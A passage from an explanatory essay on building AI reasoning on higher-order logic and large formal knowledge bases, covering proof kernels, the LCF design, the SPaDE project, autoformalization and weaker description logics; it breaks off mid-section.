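# Building AI Reasoning on Higher-Order Logic and Large Formal Knowledge Bases

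## Formal knowledge bases, higher-order logic and proof checking

A formal knowledge base is a store of definitions, axioms and proved statements in a logic exact enough for a machine to check every entry and reason from it. Today's large ones hold mostly mathematics, along with proofs about hardware and software. Some researchers propose that advanced AI systems keep their knowledge in a very large base of this kind, written in higher-order logic, and reach conclusions by formal proof while a small program checks each step. The proposal draws on logic that Gödel, Church, Turing and Henkin worked out between about 1930 and 1950, and on a way of building software that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s.

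### A small theory, from axioms to a theorem

A formal system consists of a language with an exact grammar, some axioms and some rules of inference. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, and a rule of inference derives a new statement from existing ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. This makes checking a finished proof routine for a machine, however hard the proof was to find.

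Here is a very small theory of addition. Its language has a name for zero, a function s that takes each number to the next one, and the sign +. It has two axioms, which hold for all x and y:

- A1: x + 0 = x
- A2: x + s(y) = s(x + y)

Definitions supply abbreviations: 1 stands for s(0) and 2 stands for s(s(0)). A definition of this sort adds a name and no new assumption, which makes it what logicians call a conservative extension. Two rules of inference are enough for now. One may put any term in place of a variable, and one may replace a term by another that is equal to it. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 runs as follows:

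1. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), from A2 with s(0) for x and 0 for y
2. s(0) + 0 = s(0), from A1 with s(0) for x
3. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)), from line 1, replacing equals by line 2
4. 1 + 1 = 2, from line 3 and the definitions

A program can check this without any notion of what a number is, because each step is a matter of matching patterns of symbols.

### Induction in first-order and higher-order logic

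The same two axioms yield 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on, with a separate proof for each number. They do not yield the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x, because the axioms also hold in structures other than the ordinary numbers. One such structure consists of the ordinary numbers and two extra objects, a and b, each of which is its own successor. In this structure, a + n = a and b + n = b for every ordinary number n, anything plus a is b, and anything plus b is a. Both axioms hold, but 0 + a is b, so the general statement is false there.

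Mathematicians close this gap with induction: if 0 has some property, and if s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The phrase "some property" is where the two kinds of logic part. In first-order logic, "for all" and "there exists" range over objects only, here numbers, so no single first-order statement can begin "for every property". The usual substitute is a template with one axiom for every formula φ of the language:

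[φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) ⇒ φ(s(x)))] ⇒ ∀x φ(x)

(∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", and ∀ means "for all".) The template generates infinitely many axioms, but a machine can easily recognise whether a given statement is one of them. Adding these axioms to Robinson arithmetic, a list of seven basic axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, gives Peano Arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers.

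Higher-order logic also quantifies over properties, relations and functions. Benzmüller and Miller (2014), in *Automation of Higher-Order Logic*, use induction as their leading example of what this buys, since one axiom now does the work of the infinite list:

∀P ([P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) ⇒ P(s(x)))] ⇒ ∀x P(x))

The missing theorem has a short proof. Let P be the property of being a number x such that 0 + x = x. Zero has P by A1. Suppose y has P, so that 0 + y = y. Then 0 + s(y) = s(0 + y) by A2, which equals s(y), so s(y) also has P. By induction, every number has P.

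First-order Peano Arithmetic proves this theorem just as easily, but its template covers only those properties that some formula of the language defines, whereas the higher-order axiom, on its most natural reading, covers all properties. The same encyclopedia's entry *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains that if one adds to the higher-order axiom that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, every structure that satisfies the three statements is a copy of the natural numbers. No first-order theory can characterize the natural numbers in this way, because any first-order theory with a countably infinite model also has an uncountable one.

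Proofs can also be much shorter in higher-order arithmetic than in first-order arithmetic, as Gödel pointed out in 1936 and Parikh proved in 1973. Benzmüller and Miller also cite George Boolos, who in 1987 presented a theorem of first-order logic about 60 characters long. Its shortest first-order proof would not fit in the known universe, but it can be proved in a few pages in higher-order logic. These are constructed examples, so they don't show how often the gap appears in ordinary work.

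### Church's simple types

Unrestricted quantification over properties can lead to contradiction, as Bertrand Russell found in the logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879. Let R be the property of being a property that does not apply to itself. Then R applies to itself if and only if it does not.

Alonzo Church's remedy, published in 1940 as a simplification of an earlier one by Russell, is to give every expression a type. There are two basic types, individuals (written ι) and truth values (written o). For any types α and β there is also a type α → β of functions from α to β, and all other types are built this way. A property of individuals is a function of type ι → o, which returns "true" for the individuals that have the property. A relation between two individuals has type ι → ι → o and takes its arguments one at a time. A property of properties has type (ι → o) → o. Russell's R would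 have to take itself as an argument, and no type in the hierarchy allows that, so the expression that leads to the contradiction is ungrammatical.

Church also used the letter λ to name functions. The expression λn. 4n + 3 denotes the function that takes n to 4n + 3, and applying it to 5 gives 23. In the induction proof above, the property P is λx. (0 + x = x). The logical words are functions too. "Not" has type o → o, and "for all individuals" is a property of properties, true of a property when every individual has it.

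Nothing in this confines the language to mathematics. The entry *Church’s Type Theory* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia takes the sentence "Napoleon has all the properties of a great general", reads it as attributing to him every property that all great generals share, and writes:

∀p [∀g (GreatGeneral(g) ⇒ p(g)) ⇒ p(Napoleon)]

Here p ranges over properties of individuals, so the formula has no direct first-order counterpart.

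Church's full system has six rules of inference and a short list of axioms. The axioms cover propositional logic, the quantifiers, the identity of functions that agree on every argument, the selection of a member from a non-empty set, and the existence of infinitely many individuals. The types also have drawbacks. Benzmüller and Miller note that no set can contain both a member of A and a subset of A, since the two have different types, and that Church's own treatment has a separate set of natural numbers for every type. Later systems reduce these drawbacks with type variables, which let one definition serve many types.

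### What a proof system can and cannot capture

The claim that the induction axiom uniquely characterizes the numbers depended on "every property" covering all properties without exception. Logicians make such claims precise with models. A model assigns a domain of objects to each type and a meaning to each symbol, and a statement is valid if it is true in every model. In a standard model, the type α → β contains all functions from α to β. In 1950 Leon Henkin defined a broader class, now called general or Henkin models, in which α → β may contain only some of these functions, provided that every expression of the language still has a value.

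Under Henkin semantics, a valid statement must hold in more models, so fewer statements are valid, and Henkin showed that these are exactly the ones with proofs. First-order logic also has this property, called completeness. The drawback is that some models contain strays again, so the axioms no longer single out the natural numbers. Induction still proves 0 + x = x, which rules out the pair a and b from the earlier example, but subtler strays remain. In some Henkin models, the individuals and the sets of individuals are both countably infinite, even though Cantor's theorem, that a collection always has more subsets than members, holds in them. The function that would pair the individuals with the sets exists outside the model but is missing from its types.

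Under standard semantics, no sound proof system for higher-order logic can prove every valid statement. This follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931), which shows that any consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic (Robinson's seven axioms are enough) has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Under standard semantics, the higher-order axioms for arithmetic have only one model, up to isomorphism, so for every arithmetical statement, either it or its negation follows from them. A proof system that could derive everything that follows would therefore settle every arithmetical question, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

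Any statement that is unprovable in one system becomes provable in a system that adds it as an axiom. The theorem therefore does not show that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense, as people often think. The enlarged system has gaps of its own, so a knowledge base will never settle every question, however much it grows, and the absence of a proof is no evidence that a statement is false. This is probably not much of a handicap in everyday use. The usual axioms of set theory more than suffice for ordinary mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experience has shown the axioms of Church's system to be sufficient for most purposes.

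Undecidability is a separate and more practical limit. In the 1930s Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can always determine, in finitely many steps, whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually reach a proof of the statement if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever, and someone who has watched it for a week can't tell whether a proof is still to come. First-order logic is already undecidable, so undecidability alone is not a reason to stay with it. Avoiding undecidability requires narrower theories. For example, arithmetic with addition but not multiplication is decidable, and Alfred Tarski showed that the first-order theory of the real numbers with both operations is too.

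It can thus be undecidable whether a proof exists, but an algorithm can always check whether a given list of lines is a proof. The whole proposal depends on this difference.

### The kernel and the LCF design

Around 1972 Milner wrote a proof checker for the Logic for Computable Functions, a formalism of the logician Dana Scott. Lawrence Paulson, who later created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Isabelle* that the experience led Milner to seek a compromise between fully automatic proving, which seemed impossibly difficult, and checking single steps by hand, which seemed impossibly tedious. The result, around 1977, was Edinburgh LCF, a programmable proof checker.

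Its central device is an abstract data type, as *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes. In ML, the programming language Milner's group created for the purpose, a programmer can declare a type and fix a short list of functions as the only way to make values of that type. Milner declared a type named thm, for theorems, and made its functions the inference rules of the logic. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) works through the rule for "and", whose function takes a thm value for φ and another for ψ and returns one for φ ∧ ψ. ML's type checker rejects any program that makes a thm value another way. The code that defines thm is called the kernel.

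Milner also chose this design because he kept running out of memory. The computer can discard each proof step once the kernel has performed it, since only the rules can produce a value of type thm.

Most of the software then sits outside the kernel. Users usually work backwards from a goal, using programs called tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns subgoals that are supposed to suffice for it, together with a function that should build the theorem once someone has proved the subgoals. That function may be faulty, but it has to go through the kernel, so the worst outcome is a failed proof. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) makes the same point about the large set of tools around Isabelle's kernel, where a bug can cause an error message but not a false theorem. The kernel accepts only valid steps, whether they come from a tactic, a search program, a neural network that nobody understands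 or an attacker.

Kernels can be very small. John Harrison's overview of his proof assistant, *HOL Light*, lists ten primitive rules of inference and essentially one built-in logical constant, equality. A programmer's online notes, also titled *HOL Light*, put the kernel at about 396 lines of code in a September 2016 version, excluding blank lines and comments. Even if this informal count is somewhat off, a person can read the whole kernel in an afternoon.

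Paulson and colleagues credit this design with the good soundness record of modern systems. The design did not guarantee soundness, however, and Paulson recalls that users of the early LCF systems found a serious bug every year or so. Researchers have since used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that the rules of HOL Light are sound and that an implementation of its kernel follows them. No kernel can check whether its axioms are true or whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The second limitation becomes pressing when software translates ordinary language into formal statements (autoformalization).

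### Proof assistants, automated provers and libraries

A proof assistant is software in which people write statements and proofs and have them checked. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL are proof assistants for higher-order logic, all descended from Edinburgh LCF. An automated theorem prover searches for a proof without human guidance. The review article *Mechanical Mathematicians* illustrates the difference with a simple fact about greatest common divisors. Writing a proof that a proof assistant accepts can easily take a person 15 or 30 minutes, while an automated prover finds one within seconds. Many proof assistants now call automated provers for such routine proofs.

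In *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library in which Communication is Prioritized*, Farmer defines a theory as a language plus a set of axioms, and a formal library as a network of theories in which translations carry theorems from one theory to another. Such a library is the closest existing thing to the proposed knowledge base. Libraries account for much of the size of a modern system. Paulson and colleagues report that the Isabelle distribution grew from 324 kilobytes in 1986 to 133 megabytes in 2019. Farmer lists ten large libraries, each tied to its own proof assistant, and they do not all use the same logic.

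Lean, one of the ten, uses dependent type theory, which is richer than Church's system because a type can depend on a value. For each number n, Lean has a type of lists of length n, whereas Isabelle/HOL has a type of lists but no type of n-element lists, as *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) observes. An Isabelle/HOL user who cares about length therefore states it as a condition in the theorem. The same paper argues that the simpler type system avoids technical difficulties with equality, sets and performance that seem to plague constructive type theories. Lean also keeps proofs as objects for its kernel to check, while an LCF system can discard them, but the argument for trusting either is much the same.

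### What "superhuman" means here

Superhuman reasoning here means finding proofs that people could not find but that a simple program can check. According to *Mechanical Mathematicians*, researchers in the 1960s dreamed of programs that would produce long proofs beyond any human's ability, but for decades automated provers were too weak even to help.

The best-known early success is the Robbins problem, the question of whether every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A Robbins algebra has an operation + that is commutative and associative, and an operation − such that −(−(x + y) + −(x + −y)) = x. Herbert Robbins, Edward Huntington, Tarski and many of Tarski's students tried to settle the question and failed. William McCune reported in 1997 that his program EQP had found a proof. The program proved what strong mathematicians could not, but the conditions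 were about as favourable as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Automated Reasoning* (2001), people already knew that it was enough to show that some x and y satisfy x + y = x, and EQP had special machinery for commutative and associative operations. The problem was also purely about equations, which are a small part of first-order logic.

People might not learn much from such a proof. Farmer complains that the formal proofs written in proof assistants are very good at certifying that something is true but often poor at conveying why. If no person could have found a proof, there may well be no person who can follow it, and then the only reason to believe the theorem is that the kernel accepted the proof.

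## The case for one shared knowledge base in higher-order logic

A small kernel can check the proofs of a prover of any strength, but the prover can use only what is already written in its logic. Supporters of a shared knowledge base therefore argue that someone or something has to write human knowledge in that form. If every group uses its own logic and library, no prover can easily combine their results, so supporters want one base, or many that join into one. They want its logic to be expressive enough for every subject, and they think higher-order logic is the simplest one that qualifies. People have never had the time to write such a base or search it properly for proofs, but AI systems are starting to do both.

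Few people hold every part of this view. Many want a shared formal knowledge base but don't much mind which logic it uses, and neither did the people who first proposed one.

### From the Advice Taker to the QED Manifesto

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the Advice Taker. It would store knowledge as sentences of formal logic and choose actions by deducing consequences from them. In his main example, the program must deduce from general facts about walking and driving that a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport should walk to his car and drive there. People could make such a program smarter by adding facts, without rewriting its code. *Formal reasoning* (1975), a text from McCarthy's files at Stanford, argues that logic suits this job because first-order logic and set theory can express statements about any subject, and logical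 consequence is exact enough for a program to apply.

Logic has a particular advantage when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose three blocks stand in a row. The left one is green, the right one is blue, and nobody knows the colour of the middle one. Some green block must be next to a block that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it isn't, the green block on the left is next to it. A list of facts about each block doesn't contain this conclusion, but a logic with "or" and "there exists" can derive it in a few steps. Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, argued that only systems based on formal logic and deduction had dealt with problems of incomplete knowledge, and that probably no others could.

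The closest ancestor of the present proposal is the unsigned *QED Manifesto* (1994), which proposed a computer system containing all important mathematical knowledge, with a mechanical check on every entry. It argued that no mathematician can know all the important results any longer, and that a checked base would let people build on a theorem without examining its foundations. It also argued that engineers would find in the system the mathematics they needed to model microprocessors and aircraft. The manifesto gave nine reasons in all and said that the cultural one might be the most important, comparing the project's effort and rewards to those of the great pyramids.

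The QED Manifesto proposed building the whole system on a "root logic" simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that many people could independently write checkers and run them over the entire base. It suggested Primitive Recursive Arithmetic as a candidate, which is far weaker than higher-order logic and has no explicit quantifiers. The base would handle stronger logics indirectly. Where mathematicians disagree about the axioms behind a theorem, it would contain the statement that a certain finite list of formulas is a proof of the theorem from those axioms. Arithmetic can settle that claim because the list is finite. The manifesto also warned against looking for a single ideal logic.

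About thirty researchers attended a workshop on QED, and Argonne National Laboratory's report records that virtually all of them thought the project worth pursuing. It later stalled, and Freek Wiedijk, who names Bob Boyer as one of the main people behind the QED manifesto, attributed the failure mainly to the small number of people working on formalization. He thought one cause was the lack of a "killer application". Someone who formalized a result worked hard and ended up with an archive of files that looked like computer programs.

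The QED Manifesto describes its project as largely independent of AI. The knowledge base was meant for mathematicians and engineers, and its soundness did not depend on whether a human, a dumb program or a smart program contributed a proof. The plan looks attractive again largely for this reason, since AI systems could supply the labour that QED never found. Josef Urban, a Czech computer scientist, was already working in this direction in the 2000s. He translated the large library of the proof assistant Mizar into problems for automated provers and used machine learning to pick helpful facts for each proof, in pursuit of what he calls computer-understandable mathematics and science. Mizar's library is built on set theory in first-order logic, so higher-order logic was not essential to his programme either.

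### How SPaDE would work

Higher-order logic is essential to SPaDE (Synthetic Philosophy and Deductive Engineering), a project by Roger Bishop Jones, a retired software engineer. According to SPaDE's project history, he began it when the progress of generative AI after ChatGPT persuaded him that AI agents could help him write the code. SPaDE is one man's unfinished design, and he has published no results from it. It is still worth following in detail because Jones specifies how the parts would fit together, while most supporters of a formal knowledge base argue only that someone should build one.

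All knowledge in SPaDE takes the form of abstract syntax, the structure of an expression without any particular notation. The logic is Cambridge HOL, the variant of Church's type theory behind HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. It has only four kinds of term: variables, constants, applications of a function to an argument, and abstractions (the λ-expressions). For example, the theorem that 0 + x = x for every x is the constant ∀ applied to an abstraction over x. The body of the abstraction applies = to 0 + x and then to x, and 0 + x is the constant + applied to 0 and then to x. Two proof assistants may print this theorem differently, but its structure is the same. Jones thinks notation matters only for communication, which he leaves to language models. The knowledge base could also include databases and other formal languages, either as plain data, with a new name for each value, or through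 a semantic embedding.

The next layer is a distributed repository of theories. (The QED Project also planned a single repository spread over many sites.) According to SPaDE's *Knowledge Repository Architecture Overview*, a theory consists of links to its parent theories and a list of extensions. Each extension introduces new names, gives them types and states a constraint on what they can mean. A theory of ordered pairs, for example, could introduce three functions called pair, first and second, with the constraint:

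∀x ∀y (first(pair(x, y)) = x ∧ second(pair(x, y)) = y)

The contributor would normally also prove that suitable functions exist whatever the earlier theories describe, which makes the extension conservative. A constraint that adds no new names is either already provable or a new axiom.

A theory together with all its ancestors forms a context, and every proof takes place in exactly one context. Someone verifying a compiler would pick parent theories that define the programming language and leave topology out. A theorem proved in one context remains valid in any context that includes that one, so nobody has to prove the theorem again.

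If thousands of groups contribute, some will use the same name for different things. Jones therefore identifies each name by its place in a tree of folders, using something like a relative file path, which gives a number of levels to go up and then a path down. The tree has no fixed top, so two groups that have never been in contact can merge their repositories by adding a folder above both. Jones intends this to work even for groups that originated in different parts of the cosmos. Each theory also carries a signed cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, so that anyone building on the theory could detect later changes to it.

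SPaDE departs furthest from the LCF design in its kernel. Jones objects that sending every step through a kernel makes computation hopelessly slow. To establish the product of two 1,000-digit numbers, the kernel has to work through the arithmetic one inference at a time, even though the processor could multiply them directly. As he points out, most LCF systems already make exceptions for some calculations.

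SPaDE accepts theorems from more than one source. Each theorem carries the digital signature of the person or program that derived it, which Jones calls an authority, and a record of the authorities behind the earlier results it depends on. A kernel that applies the primitive rules of HOL is one authority. Others could include a fast evaluator that runs executable definitions directly, outside provers, and anyone with a private key. If a proof relied on both the kernel and the evaluator, the theorem's tag would name both. Users choose the level of assurance they require and see only theorems that meet it. A similar filter hides sensitive theorems from people without clearance.

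This weakens the guarantee that made formal proof attractive. A digital signature shows who vouched for a theorem and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the theorem is true. A cautious user can restore the LCF guarantee by asking for theorems that only the kernel has signed, but this excludes everything that needed heavy computation. The design is also inconsistent about where theorems are stored. In one overview the repository may store them, while in the repository's specification the specialist reasoners keep them.

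These reasoners search for the proofs. In SPaDE's *Deductive Engineering*, Jones gives each context its own specialist, and elsewhere he models the specialists on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network would suggest promising proof steps, and a tree search would try them. If a calculus specialist encountered a subproblem purely about whole numbers, it would subcontract it to the specialist for the arithmetic theory among its context's ancestors. Specialists would learn from these jobs and, between jobs, from exploring their own contexts. Where several specialists cover the same domain, Jones imagines a market in which they bid for work.

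SPaDE would run as a server that AI agents, rather than people, would use directly. Agents would reach it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for calling outside tools. An agent would talk to a human client, turn the client's wishes into a formal specification, and ask SPaDE for a design with a proof that the design meets the specification.

Very little of this exists. The first prototype described in SPaDE's *Early KR prototyping* is a server that creates, reads and extends files in a simple format but cannot reason. Jones writes in SPaDE's *Deductive Intelligence (di directory)* that the ideas for the neural specialists are "embryonic" and his familiarity with the technology is "non-existent". He plans to start with propositional logic, which has no quantifiers.

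### Jones's three claims

The first claim is that higher-order logic is a universal representation for declarative knowledge. SPaDE's *Universal Foundational Institutions* defines a declarative language as one whose sentences are true or false depending on the state of some domain, so asserting a sentence rules out some possible states. A logic is universal if every declarative language can be translated into it with its meaning preserved. On the project's home page, *Synthetic Philosophy and Deductive Engineering*, Jones calls higher-order logic the simplest of several universal representations.

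Gödel's theorem is no objection to this claim, because the theorem limits what a system can prove and the claim is about what a language can express. The QED Manifesto had made a similar but weaker claim, that a very simple logic could describe all the important logics. That root logic would only describe proofs in a stronger logic. A statement that a proof of P exists does not mean the same as P, and Jones wants to express P itself.

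The claim of universality has good historical support within mathematics. For more than a century mathematicians have been able to translate nearly all of their subject into set theory, and higher-order logic with a strong enough axiom of infinity is nearly as powerful. Jones plans to strengthen that axiom so that SPaDE can embed the language of Lean, so his universal logic is somewhat stronger than the HOL of existing systems. He also extends the claim to science and ethics. In those fields the logic would supply only an abstract model, and an interpretation outside the logic would connect the model to planets or people. This extension is much more contentious, and the page he set aside for the full argument, SPaDE's *On the Expressivenes of Declarative Languages*, is still a placeholder.

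Jones's second claim is that formal theories are perfect information spaces. Everything that determines whether a statement is a theorem is visible in the axioms and definitions, just as chess players can see the whole board. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, without studying human games. SPaDE would likewise master a theory by exploring it, so it would not need the enormous amounts of text that language models train on.

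The analogy holds as far as information goes, but AlphaZero also relied on chess having a few dozen legal moves per position, games that always end, and self-play that always provides an opponent of the right strength. A prover can introduce any lemma at any point, its search may never end, and it has no opponent. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which adapts the AlphaZero approach to proofs in Lean, is better evidence on whether these differences matter than anything in SPaDE.

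The third claim is that deduction should subsume computation. An ordinary program takes in data and returns data, and people have to remember what the output means and trust that the program computes what they think it does. Under Jones's "deductive paradigm", every result would be a theorem. A payroll program would return a proved statement that, under the definitions in a named theory, a certain employee is owed a certain amount.

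Proving each result by primitive inference would take far more computation than running the program. SPaDE's solution is to prove once that an algorithm produces only statements the primitive rules could have derived, then run it at full speed and accept its output as theorems. Proof methods are algorithms too, so the system could in principle improve itself by proving a better method correct and then adopting it. Someone or something still has to prove the algorithms correct, which has been slow work for people, and Jones is counting on AI to do it.

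### From autoformalization to general reasoning

Jones expects his specialists to teach themselves, whereas Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2020 for drawing on the vast amount of knowledge that people have already written down. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises his proposal as a loop in which a translation program would read an informal statement and generate several candidate formal versions. A reasoner would try to prove them and keep only those whose proofs a formal checker accepts. It would then compare the remaining versions with the original text to see whether they mean the same thing. Statements that pass could serve as training examples for both programs, and the loop could continue through the whole literature. Szegedy hoped the result would be a system that reasons well in general.

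Checking the proofs also catches many mistranslations, because they are false and can't be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the translator drops the condition on n, the statement is false, since 3² + 4² = 5², and no proof of it will pass the check. But if the translator adds a condition that no number satisfies, the statement is trivially true and easy to prove. Szegedy's last step, the comparison of meanings, has to catch errors of this kind.

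Min and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that skill in mathematics carries over to other subjects. Emberson and Edelman (2026) found that models that do well on mathematics benchmarks tend to do well on programming and other reasoning. Pang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model by reinforcement learning only on mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify, and its reasoning improved in several other domains.

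Both findings fit Szegedy's argument, but neither tests it. A correlation across benchmarks could mean that larger and better-trained models do better at everything. The training result is stronger evidence because it involves an intervention. But it supports training on problems with verifiable answers, and a program can often verify an answer without a formal proof or knowledge base, for instance by comparing a final number.

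### Whole theories instead of single statements

Most work on autoformalization translates one theorem at a time. Min and colleagues think this overlooks the hard part, which is building the theory a theorem depends on. For example, to state and prove Pythagoras's theorem formally in Euclidean geometry, someone first has to choose primitive notions, such as points and the relation of lying on the same side of a line, and state axioms for them. They then have to use these to define angles and triangles, and add notation, basic lemmas and tactics. The best method reported in the paper translates 71.4% of the top-level statements correctly, but only after people have written all the lower levels by hand. According to the paper, no current method attempts those levels.

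They therefore call for software that formalizes complete theories as one coherent library of definitions, axioms, lemmas, proofs and the links between them. Big projects already work this way. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is a single statement, but formalizing it took 11 years because the team had to build many interconnected definitions and lemmas. The Liquid Tensor Experiment took a year and a half, and its team had to formalize a substantial part of a new field, condensed mathematics, before they could even state their theorem.

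AI has greatly shortened some of this work. People needed a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread among large numbers. The company Math Inc. formalized a sharper version in three weeks with AI assistance. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's contribution. Min and colleagues point out that Math Inc. could draw on Mathlib, the main library for Lean, which already contained the necessary complex analysis, and that human experts had first broken the proof down into small lemmas. In a field without such a library, someone would have to create one first. The speed-up therefore supports the case for a shared base, because the AI was fast partly due to the theories people had spent years building.

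In their most ambitious argument, Min and colleagues suggest that once mathematics, science and engineering are all in one formal codebase, software could search it for patterns that recur in distant fields, turn them into new abstractions and use those to prove new results. Mathematicians have used new abstractions to make arguments that nobody could have stated before. Galois proved that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree, and the modern form of his argument rests on the abstract concept of a group. Alexander Grothendieck's étale cohomology eventually made it possible for Pierre Deligne to prove the Weil conjectures.

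Their paper supports large, coherent formal theories, but it does not argue for higher-order logic in Church's sense. Most of their examples are in Lean, and they also want autoformalization into the specialised languages that engineers use for access policies, network protocols and hardware. Jones would need a further argument to show that these theories should all share one logic.

### Formalizing all published mathematics

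*Formalizing All Indexed Mathematics as a Benchmark for General Reasoning* (Mayeux, 2026) proposes formalizing every indexed publication and keeping the result up to date as new papers appear, the largest concrete target so far. MathSciNet, the main database of the mathematical literature, listed 4.5 million publications as of 2025. Arnaud Mayeux, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expects the formal versions to fit in a relatively small data centre. He observes that Mathlib is more like a textbook series than a catalogue, because its contributors select and polish what goes in. He thinks the decisive moment will come when formalization outpaces the production of new mathematics.

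Mayeux treats this as a benchmark because he thinks a general AI system must be able to do at least the basic things people can do, including verifying advanced mathematics, and must therefore contain all indexed mathematics in formal form. This doesn't follow, because a mathematician can check a difficult paper without knowing the rest of the literature, and an AI system might formalize what it needs when it needs it. The benchmark is a good test of ability, since a system that could formalize 4.5 million papers would have shown a great deal, but it doesn't show that a general reasoner needs to store the resulting database.

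Mayeux also tried out a small piece of the programme. Localization is a standard construction that adds fractions to an algebraic structure, much as fractions extend the whole numbers. Dilatation, a recent generalization, adds only chosen fractions. Mathlib already contained localization, and Mayeux reused much of that material in his formalization of dilatations, which is still in progress. He did most of the work himself because, he reports, current AI systems could not formalize the construction correctly. His experience covers only one construction, and the three-week result from Math Inc. suggests that AI systems are more capable than this.

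### The motives and the premises behind them

These authors want a formal base for several different reasons, and the reasons do not all support the same design.

One goal is to get trustworthy answers from a prover that is stronger than its users. This requires a sound kernel and users who can tell whether a formal statement expresses the question they care about. *The QED Manifesto* concedes that no mechanical method can guarantee that it does. The goal does not require a large knowledge base or a universal logic. Any logic with a good checker will do if it can express the question.

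Reuse is the benefit that comes closest to requiring a single shared base. Min and colleagues stress that collaborators can build on each other's formal proofs without reading them, and Mayeux's work with localization is a small example. Reuse depends as much on social conditions as on technical ones. Contributors have to agree on definitions, or at least be able to translate between them, and old work has to remain usable when the software changes. Mayeux considers compatibility between versions of Lean crucial because mathematicians will not spend time on formal proofs that may be obsolete in a few years. A federation of libraries in different logics could give much the same benefit if translation between them worked well. The manifesto considers this alternative but is doubtful because of the long history of incompatibility between proof systems.

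A checker also provides an unlimited training signal, because it can judge any number of attempted proofs at low cost and without human graders. Min and colleagues add that formal reasoning can improve through search as well as through learning from data, which may eventually plateau. But the learner needs enough problems worth solving, and Jones and Min disagree about where to find them. A system exploring arithmetic on its own could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever without learning anything useful. The kernel can confirm that each theorem is correct, but not that it is interesting. Jones relies on self-exploration and on the tasks that specialists pass to one another. Min and colleagues think the statements worth proving are the ones that matter to people, so autoformalization has to supply them. If they are right, the supply of good questions limits how much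 a system can learn from the checker.

The choice of logic matters most when the motive is discovery by refactoring. The proof that a whole number has only one negative has exactly the same steps as the proof that a non-zero fraction has only one reciprocal. A program that detected this could state one theorem covering every operation with the properties those proofs use, which is the beginning of group theory. Higher-order logic can quantify over operations directly, so the general theorem is a single statement in the same language as its instances. But the program can only detect the similarity if both proofs are in a form it can compare, which favours using one logic over many.

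Another premise is that important abstractions can be found by compressing what people already know. History only partly supports this. Galois and Grothendieck each transformed a field with new abstractions, but both were pursuing particular results, and neither had a formal library to compress. Min and colleagues report that existing methods for learning abstractions fall well short of what their plan requires.

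Safety guarantees are the most demanding use of a formal knowledge base. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would have developers prove that a system's actions stay within acceptable bounds. The proof would be about a formal model of the world and a formal definition of harm, so the guarantee depends on the model being accurate and the definition being right. The QED Manifesto addressed this limitation in 1994, in reply to critics who accused its proponents of believing that proofs could guarantee the behaviour of physical devices. At best, verification shows that one mathematical theory agrees with another, such as the specification of a chip and a description of its gates. It cannot show that the real gates match the description or that the specification is what anybody wants. Engineers can reduce both uncertainties by testing the chip. For an AI system acting among people, someone would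 first have to write the specification, and a larger library of mathematics would not supply it.

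## The case for weaker logics and specialised reasoners

SPaDE depends on a language that can express almost anything and on provers that can reason in it fast enough to be useful. Many researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores facts in forms a program can reason from, doubt that one system can have both. Some weaken the language until reasoning takes little computation. Others keep an expressive language but replace general proof search with many fast programs that each handle one kind of problem. The main example of the second approach is Cyc, a project that has spent four decades writing down common sense in logic.

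### Expressiveness and tractability

In the mid-1980s, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman pointed out that the more a language can express, the longer a program may need to work out what follows from statements in it. They compared two small languages for describing classes of things. The weaker one allows descriptions such as "someone with a child, all of whose children are doctors". A program can check whether everything that fits one description must also fit another, and the time this takes grows roughly as the square of the descriptions' length. The stronger language adds a single construct, which narrows a relation such as "child" to "male child", and every known method for the same check then takes exponential time in the worst case.

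Researchers now call languages of this family description logics. A knowledge base in one of them might define two classes as follows:

- Parent ≡ Person ⊓ ∃hasChild.Person
- Grandparent ≡ Person ⊓ ∃hasChild.Parent

Here ⊓ means "and", and ∃hasChild.Person is the class of things with at least one child who is a person. The definitions imply that every grandparent is a parent. A grandparent is a person with a child who is a parent, and every parent is a person. So a grandparent is a person with a child who is a person, which is the definition of a parent.

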